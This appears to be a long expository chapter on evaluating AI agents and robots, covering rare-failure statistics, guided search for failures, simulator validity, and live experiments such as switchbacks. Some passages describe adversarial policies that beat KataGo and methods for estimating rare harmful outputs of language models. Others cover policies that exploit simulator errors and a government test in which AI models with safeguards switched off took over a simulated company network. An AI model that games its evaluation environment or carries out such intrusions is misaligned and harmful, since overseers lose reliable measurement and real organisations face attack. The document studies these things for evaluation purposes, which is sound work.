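Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because the true rate may be far below the upper limit of 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, if a robot's sensors miss half of all collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate doubles to 6/n. The episodes must also resemble normal use and be independent, so a thousand repeats of one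 episode in a deterministic simulator count as a single episode.

### Miles without a fatal crash

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

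That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

The calculation takes into account only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already had. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident people end up depends heavily on how confident they were at the start.

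### Failure rates, single failures and worst cases

Experimenters can find failures with far fewer episodes if they don't choose the test conditions at random, but the results then support different claims than random testing would. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails under condition x, such as a road layout or an opponent.

| Claim | Quantity | Evidence that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
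| How often the agent fails in normal use | The average of f(x) over the conditions of normal use | Random episodes, or deliberately dangerous ones reweighted to match normal use |
| The agent can fail | f(x) is above zero for some x | One confirmed failure, however the experimenter found it |
| How badly the agent does in the worst case | The highest f(x) over all permitted conditions | The worst condition found shows that the worst case is at least that bad; ruling out anything worse takes a proof or an exhaustive check |

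If an agent always crashes on one of a million equally common road layouts and never on the others, its failure rate is one in a million, but its worst-case failure probability is 100%.

### Searching for bad starting conditions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a search for starting conditions that cause failure. The tests used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained for.

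Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier versions of the agent, saved during its training, which failed much more often. They then searched for a failure by drawing many starting conditions at random, running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until the agent failed.

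The same predictions can help estimate the failure rate. The program runs risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur and gives each resulting failure proportionally less weight.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided by predictions | Reported reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| To find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
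| To estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| To estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. Those for the failure rate are for an estimate that falls within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time.)

Estimation gains much less than search because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate. Both search and estimation depend on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training had removed all the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictions would be wrong about where the agent fails.

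The researchers also used both methods to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoids saved at different stages of training. Thirty-six of them never failed in random testing, so that method couldn't rank them. The humanoid chosen with the guided method was over three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

### Dangerous traffic at its true weight

A car's risk depends on how a trip starts and on what other drivers do throughout it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the surrounding traffic. Most simulated vehicles drive as humans do in recorded data. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

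Very few moments in ordinary driving can lead to a crash, so the network would normally have almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the non-critical moments from its training data, which in one demonstration were 99.3% of all time steps.

In a basic test on a two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of episodes in the dangerous traffic and in about one in six million in ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the crash rates from the dangerous traffic matched those from ordinary traffic, including the rates for separate types of crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 episodes in the dangerous traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary traffic. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was about 940-fold.

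The team then drove a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

These are estimates of the failure rate in Feng and colleagues' model of normal traffic. The researchers varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out conditions such as weather, so the estimates exclude crashes that happen only in fog.

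The sampling method can also miss failures that the model does include. Suppose a car has two faults, each of which causes one crash in a million trips, and the traffic learns to trigger only one of them. Most estimates would then be about half the true crash rate. Occasionally the other fault would cause a crash by chance, and that crash would be weighted so heavily that the estimate would be far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces plenty of failures.

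### Rare failures of language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody saw during testing will occur after release, because companies run language models so often. Small risks also add up over the steps of a long task, as they did for robot B on the painted line.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured error rates on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers a program can vary. The errors clustered around particular values. In one problem about sweetened coffee, 86% of a model's errors occurred when the ratio included exactly one part water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. Kim and colleagues learned which values caused errors, sampled them more often and reweighted the results to correct for this. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random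 sampling.

Two models had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one problem, a difference that an ordinary test would hardly have detected. But the method learns from the model's own errors, so it needs examples of them. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few errors to study.

For rarer events, a tester can split the path to failure into stages. If each of six stages follows from the previous one a tenth of the time, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million, but the tester can estimate each stage's probability from a modest sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of method for harmful outputs with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished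 answers that the model's internal activity suggests are heading for the failure. Both methods need a measure of how close the model is to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small test. They estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. If p is the probability for the riskiest query in n, their method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻³ for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the riskiest query is 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, in 10,000 queries and about 2% in 100,000.

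The method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover users who learn from their failed attempts.

A developer who only wants to fix failures doesn't need to know the failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have passed a few trials by how much they deserve further trials, without first estimating each prompt's failure probability.

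### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In a game, the most important condition is the opponent, and an experimenter can train one to exploit a particular agent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies but could only make legal moves.

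The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until one move before the capture.

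| KataGo's search before each move | Games won by the ring adversary |
| --- | --- |
| None, with the rule against early passes | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million steps | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's results against strong players are therefore a poor guide to its worst-case win rate, which is at most about 3% at that setting. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

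KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one new version, even though that version searched only 32 steps per move. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games even when that version searched 4,096 steps per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. The new adversaries' win rates are against programs that searched 65,536 steps per move.

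| Defence | Against earlier adversaries | Games won by a new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on hand-made ring positions | Never lost to the original | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an adversary and a defender | Lost a few per cent | 42% |
| A vision transformer, a different design of network | Lost 2.5% to the original, with less search | 78% |

All three new adversaries used variations on the ring. A fourth won 91% of games at 512 steps with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

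Anyone who tested these defences only against the original adversary would have concluded that they worked. To measure the worst case, an experimenter has to train a new opponent against each defended agent, and even if that opponent loses, another might win.

### Whether a failure found by searching matters

One objection to all such searches is that the failures they find are unrepresentative. Hardly any Go player would stumble on the ring strategy, and a prompt that took a thousand attempts to find may never occur in ordinary use. A failure rate calculated directly from the search results would therefore be misleading.

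An unchanged program's failure rate depends on who is playing it, because users and opponents, like evaluators, search for weaknesses. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A test on ordinary games would have correctly shown a failure rate near zero. Then a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others used the strategy to beat several more leading programs.

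A user who wants a harmful answer from a language model can likewise keep trying. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

Failures found by a deliberate search matter less when nobody is trying to cause them. A robot working in wind, for example, will start from its worst position only by chance, so its failure rate matters more, unless even one failure would be unacceptable. The search must also be limited to situations that could really happen. In cooperative games, an opponent rewarded for a low joint score can succeed by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that every agent scored zero against such an opponent in a coin-collecting game, because the opponent collected no coins. When the researchers restricted the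 opponent to rational play, it exposed real weaknesses in the agents.

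## Whether results in simulation predict results in the world

Feng and colleagues estimated crash rates for a car in simulated traffic. These rates apply to a real motorway only to the extent that the simulator has predictive validity, meaning that results in the simulator predict results in the world.

### Right values and right rankings

A simulator can predict how well each policy will do, and it can predict which of several policies will do best. It may manage one without the other. Suppose four policies have these success rates, in per cent:

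| Policy | Real world | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62 | 32 | 58 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 59 |
| C | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| D | 56 | 26 | 61 |

Simulator 1 underestimates all four policies by 30 points but ranks them correctly. Simulator 2 is within five points of the real-world result for every policy but ranks them in reverse order. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing among the policies, while simulator 2 is better for deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to use at all.

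A simulator that predicted every policy's value exactly would also rank the policies correctly. If its errors are small, it can misrank only policies whose real values are close. For example, if every simulated value is within five points of the real one, the simulator can't reverse the order of two policies that really differ by more than ten points.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, or with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Both are 1 for simulator 1 and −1 for simulator 2. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that small differences can change r greatly when the real scores are close together, and that Spearman's measure ignores how far apart the wrongly ranked policies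 really are. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, we take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these differences.

For simulator 2, the policies' maximum rank violations are 6, 4, 4 and 6 points, so the MMRV is 0.05. This is low even though the simulator gets the whole order wrong, because choosing the worst policy instead of the best would lower real-world performance by only six points. An MMRV therefore means little unless we also know how far apart the policies are in real-world performance.

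Pooling tasks can also make a simulator look more predictive than it is. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares ways of teaching robots from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy in both simulation and the real world, and others are hard in both, the correlation can be high even when the simulator can't rank the methods correctly on any single task. The benchmark also reports ranking errors for each task, which would reveal this problem.

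### The simulation lemma

If we know how accurate a simulator is at each step, we can put a limit on how wrong its values are. Kearns and Singh published this result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let

- ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward in any state, and
- ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, added up over all possible next states.

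If the simulator sends the agent to a wrong state 1% of the time, ε_T is 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too low and another is 0.01 too high. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the difference between a policy's simulated and real values is at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) equals the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is roughly the number of steps that affect the total reward significantly (10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99). An error in the reward can recur at each of those steps. An error in the transitions can too, but each time it may also make every later reward wrong, so the factor is squared for transition errors.

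Take a simulator that looks very good, with ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02:

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Limit on the error, original lemma | Limit on the error, Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 |

If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the original lemma allows an error as large as the highest possible value at γ = 0.99 and ten times that at γ = 0.999, so it guarantees nothing in either case. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the way the proof adds up errors. It counts another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long enough task the total exceeds 100%.

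Their own proof tracks the probability that the simulator still has right. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, or 37% after 100 steps, the same arithmetic that gave robot B its 37% chance of reaching the charging point. The resulting limit is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because two simple environments reach it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the simulator, that state gives a reward of 0.99, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of moving to another state that gives no reward and has no exit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the real value is 100 and the simulated value is about 50.

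Small errors at each step can ruin a prediction over a long task. But the damage may be slight if the agent can recover from a wrong state, as robot A does when it steps off the line. The lemma does not account for such recovery.

ε_R and ε_T are also hard to measure in practice, because they are the largest errors over all states, and checking a simulator against recorded data gives only its average error in the recorded states.

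### Policies that exploit a simulator's errors

A policy's simulated value is its real value plus an error. Training in the simulator searches for policies with high simulated values, so it favours those whose errors are large and positive, just as choosing the best of many settings favours lucky ones.

Suppose a simulated robot that touches a wall slides along it at full speed, while a real one would stop. The simulator gives correct values for every policy that keeps to the middle of the corridor. An agent trained in the simulator may discover that steering into the wall is the quickest way round a corner. It will then have the highest score in the simulator and get stuck in a real building. A hundred policies that avoid the walls could show a perfect correlation between simulation and reality, and the experimenter would still learn nothing about this one. (This isn't memorisation, since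 the trick works just as well in a new simulated building.)

Li and colleagues cite a warning by Kadian and colleagues that navigation policies trained in simulation may exploit its imperfections. The lemma gives a weaker guarantee for a policy chosen in simulation. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in simulation can fall short of the truly best one by twice the error limit, because the simulated return may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one. In the example above, with γ = 0.9, the shortfall can reach 1.8 out of 10.

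Simulators learned from data give a policy more errors to exploit, because they are reliable only near that data. *Deep SPI* (2025) constructs a case in which a policy looks like an improvement inside a learned model but does worse in the original environment than the policy that collected the data. There, the new policy leads the agent into a region where every action brings a negative reward.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure in which a learned model stands in for the game. When the player tried dancing in a closet, the model returned a message that dancing wasn't possible there but still added ten points to the score. The player concluded that "amusing" actions earn points, so a single false reward affected later decisions.

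The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing a simulator by letting a policy optimise against it, since this can reveal errors that passive checks miss. Testing the trained agent in a second, separately built simulator would also expose any behaviour that succeeds only because of a fault specific to the first.

### SIMPLER and the same policies on real robots

Much recent work avoids the worst of this problem by training policies on real data and using the simulator only to test them, so the policies cannot learn the simulator's faults. In 2024 Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robot arms, and compared simulated and real success rates over about 1,500 episodes.

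The researchers worked on two sources of error in the simulation: how the arm moved and how the scene looked. They replayed commands recorded from the real arm and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path. They also pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real surface textures onto the objects and the arm.

For one of the robots, they compared six policies on three groups of tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. These are the averages over the three groups:

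| Basis for predicting real success | Pearson r | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| Simulator with many random variations in appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |

The last row is the fixed test set again, and here it was a poor guide to which policy works.

In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, making only part of the scene realistic didn't help. The MMRV, where lower is better, was 0.087 with no visual adjustments, 0.142 when the background and drawer were realistic but the arm wasn't, and 0.050 with everything adjusted. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the original simulated arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured versions.

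In simulation, changing the robot arm's appearance affected the policy Octo-Base more than another policy, RT-1-X. To test whether this was a quirk of the simulator, Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change. This is better evidence than another correlation would be, because the prediction came before the real trial.

The correlations call for some caution, because two of the six policies were versions of the same one, from the very beginning of its training and fully trained, and a crude simulator might tell those apart. Six policies is also a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample, the r of 0.942 on the drawer tasks is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.55 to 0.99.

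### Video models as simulators

Building a scene like SIMPLER's by hand takes work, and soft objects are hard to simulate. Since 2025, several teams have used learned video models instead. Given a camera image and the robot's next movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these to choose the next movements, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

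In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used a video model to predict how well eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot would perform on five tasks, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. On 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data, the model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates lower than the real ones.

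The team then edited the starting pictures to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, and recreated those scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance the most and extra toys the least, with an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. It was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly. One reason was visible in the videos, where the robot was told to pick up a pink brush but reached for a more familiar banana.

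Other comparisons with real robots have given similar results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with 20 starting positions each, though the simulated scores were slightly too high. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a simulated ranking of eight policies that closely matched their ranking on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The simulated ranking took 100 hours of computing on graphics processors.

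*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the best figures, a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, for six RoboArena policies with 90 real sessions each. But the video model received each session's full sequence of actions in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images. Actions recorded from a real robot can also reveal the outcome, for instance when the arm goes back for a second attempt. The result shows that the model predicts the consequences of given actions well, which is easier than simulating the world while a policy chooses its actions.

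Several papers examine the errors more closely by comparing a learned model with a conventional simulator, where trials are cheap. They can't establish agreement with the real world, but they do show how a high correlation can hide a bad choice. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight policies from 300 starting states each. One video model had a correlation of 0.91, and these were its results for the three strongest policies:

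| Success in the reference simulator | Success in the video model |
| --- | --- |
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy ranked last of the three. A developer near the end of a project is choosing among such policies. The paper's own model ranked all eight policies correctly and was within seven points for each.

Simulation can overestimate weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that models trained mainly on successful demonstrations predict success too often when a policy makes mistakes, which makes weak and strong policies look more alike. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models generated videos of completed tasks even after the robot had failed to grasp the object. By that paper's fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would succeed about 18% of the time in simulation, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about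 91%.

Video models sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate real performance, so no single correction works for all of them, and each model needs its own comparison with real trials. That comparison also becomes outdated as policies change. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states.

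A simulator can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests seven video models and finds this problem even among those that track success rates well, including the best. In one case, moving a basket made the success rate collapse in the reference environment, but a video model kept predicting success. A developer could not rely on that model to find out where a robot will stop working.

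### A simulated company network without defenders

Robot researchers can check a simulator against real trials, but nobody can do that for a test of whether an AI system can break into companies. Those testers have to consider what the simulation leaves out to judge how well its results predict real ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of an invented research company, Zero Energy. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

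Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. But they are 12 attempts on one network, like 12 episodes on one level of a game. How far the result carries over to others depends on the differences that the institute lists, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* and Thesis9 in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026):

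| Difference from an attack on a real company | Likely effect on the models' success |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic protection, but no security team or other active response | Raises it |
| An error in a router's settings gave access to internal services from the start | Raises it |
| A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Raises it |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
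| No internet access and no human guidance | Lowers it |

The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. That changed the agent and not the environment, so the result applies to models the public can't use.

The router error matters most for interpreting the result. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore measured what a model can do once it can reach protected machines, and is much weaker evidence of whether it can break in from outside.

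The test also had no defenders watching for alarms, although the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team might have stopped many of these attacks or hardly any, and we can't tell which from this test. Even the models' ranking might change with defenders present, since a faster model might also set off more alarms.

One confirmed success is still enough to show that the models can discover and carry out an attack on a hardened network that nobody had prepared for them. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because more time or better tools might improve it. The next version of Zero Energy will test starts from outside the network separately from starts with a foothold, so that the two success rates can be compared.

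## Experiments on live systems

However good a simulator is, experimenters eventually have to let the agent run real equipment or deal with real people, and experiments become much harder. They can't repeat a past day with the same weather to see whether another controller would have done better. Data also arrive slowly. A cooling system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so it would take about 950 years to make the 100 million decisions that a simulated Atari agent can make in under an hour.

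Conditions also change during the trial. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue in *Position* (2026) that deployed agents should never stop learning. They list four sources of change: the agent's own actions, outside causes such as seasons and ageing hardware, new goals set by the people in charge, and situations that were absent from training. The agent's bad decisions can also harm real people during the trial.

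### Randomising users

The simplest way to compare a new policy with an old one is to assign each user to one of them at random. Apart from the policy, the two groups then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average returns is an unbiased estimate of the policy's effect. This assumes that the policy one user gets doesn't affect another user's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

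Suppose 100 people request a car and only 60 drivers are free. Either the old dispatching policy or the new one would serve 60 people if it handled every request. In a trial, each policy handles 50 of the requests, and the new one claims drivers faster. It serves 40 of its 50 riders and leaves 20 drivers for the other group. The experimenter sees success rates of 80% and 40%, although switching everybody to the new policy would still serve only 60 people. A larger trial would estimate these rates more precisely but would not remove the bias, because the two groups would still compete for drivers.

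### Switchback experiments

Experimenters can keep riders under different policies from competing at the same moment by giving everyone in a city the same policy and switching the whole city back and forth between policies. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes such designs as among the most common in the technology sector.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live test at the ride-hailing company DiDi. A reinforcement-learning dispatcher alternated with the existing one every three hours for two weeks in five cities.

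| City | Matching calls (millions) | Change in driver income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% |

The headline gain of 1.34% is an average that weights each city by its number of calls. If every city counts equally, the gain is 0.58%. The first figure suits a company that wants to know its total gain, and the second is a better guide to what a typical city would get. Both figures come from only five cities, which is a small sample.

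If two policies strictly alternate every three hours, the same one runs during the morning rush every day, because a day contains eight periods, an even number. The experimenter therefore has to vary the order from day to day or choose it at random. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) analyses designs in which a separate coin flip chooses the policy for each unit, such as a city, at set times.

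Switchbacks also depend on an assumption about carryover, which is how long a policy's effects last after it is switched off. When DiDi switches dispatch policies, drivers are still wherever the previous policy sent them. If effects last two hours, an hour of data is a fair test of a policy only if that policy also ran for the previous two hours. Longer periods leave more usable hours but fewer switches, so one unusual afternoon can change the result.

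Bojinov and colleagues work out the schedule that minimises the worst-case error. Without carryover, the best schedule is to flip a coin every period. For a 12-hour experiment with two hours of carryover, it is to flip a coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) extends the analysis to units that also affect one another, as neighbouring cities might, and shows that the best schedule can then be more complicated.

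### Cooling two buildings

A single building can't be divided into groups of users, but an experiment can alternate between controllers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) compared an agent called BCOOLER with hand-written rules from Trane, a maker of building control systems. They ran tests at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, with the controllers alternating daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every second Monday.

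To deal with carryover, Luo and colleagues discarded the data from the two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and by how much cooling the building needed, compared the controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences. This prevents a controller from looking better because it ran on cooler days, as long as the controller doesn't itself change how much cooling the building needs. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

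The savings grew during the test, for at least three possible reasons: BCOOLER retrained every night on the latest data, the engineers fixed faults in its software, and the weather turned cooler, conditions in which it saved more. Luo and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because testing each additional version of the agent would have taken weeks in the building. Both tests took place between the warm and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, so a full year might give a different figure. Trane's rules had been tuned before the test, so BCOOLER might save more in a building with poorly tuned rules.

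### When nobody can randomise

The online marketplace Tmall wanted to test prices set by reinforcement learning, but according to the economics survey it couldn't legally show customers different prices at the same time. It instead compared products priced by the agent with similar products priced by hand. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the comparison group).

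If sales per visitor rise by 8% for the treated products and by 5% for the others, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if sales per visitor would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the new policy. An experimenter can check whether the two groups moved together in the past, but can't check whether they would have kept doing so without the policy.

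A more recent case at Alibaba, which owns Tmall, shows why the choice of products matters. In July 2024, the company tested an agent that decides how much stock to reorder. The pilot covered a hand-picked tenth of its international products, and stock spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse than under the old policy. When the agent took over all international products in April 2025, the estimated reduction was one day.

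The pilot probably contained products with unusually large room for improvement. But the company also changed its method of measurement, comparing the full rollout with a simulation of the old policy, so the two figures don't show how much of the drop came from the selection. Testing a random tenth of the products would have cost no more and given a fairer forecast. By October 2025 the agent was managing the stock of more than 100,000 products.

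### Balloons over the Pacific

An earlier landmark was a controller for Loon's balloons, which carried internet equipment through the stratosphere. The balloons could control only their altitude, so they steered by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports two tests that compared a policy trained in simulation with StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller that Loon had refined over many years.

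In July 2019, two balloons flew over Peru, one with the learned controller and one with StationSeeker, and the one with the learned controller stayed closer to its target. Because there were only two balloons and they were in different places, more favorable winds could explain the difference. The second test lasted 39 days over the Pacific, where the goal was to stay within 50 km of a fixed point. The learned controller flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total, with an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. It kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power, at a location where StationSeeker was known to perform very well.

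Winds can persist for days, so consecutive hours give largely the same result, and three thousand hours is less evidence than it seems. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, adds that disturbances from higher latitudes probably made holding position easier during the campaign, and that the system might perform poorly elsewhere. Helpful winds would raise both controllers' scores, so they make the absolute performance more doubtful than the comparison.

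### Paired and blind trials on robots

Two robot laboratories can't reproduce each other's lighting, tables and cups exactly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore standardises conditions only within each pair of trials. A server picks two policies at random. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl", runs one policy, restores the scene and runs the other. The evaluator then grades how far each policy got and says which one did better, without knowing which policies they are, so can't deliberately favour one.

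In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues also had the other five policies attempt every task, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The pairwise ranking agreed with this exhaustive one better than the ranking from a conventional test did, in which every policy ran 44 episodes on 17 standard tasks. The check somewhat favors RoboArena, since two sevenths of the exhaustive rollouts were the paired trials themselves and the rest took place in the same scenes. Because the scene, task and lighting all change from pair to pair, it is also hard to tell which of them made a policy fail.

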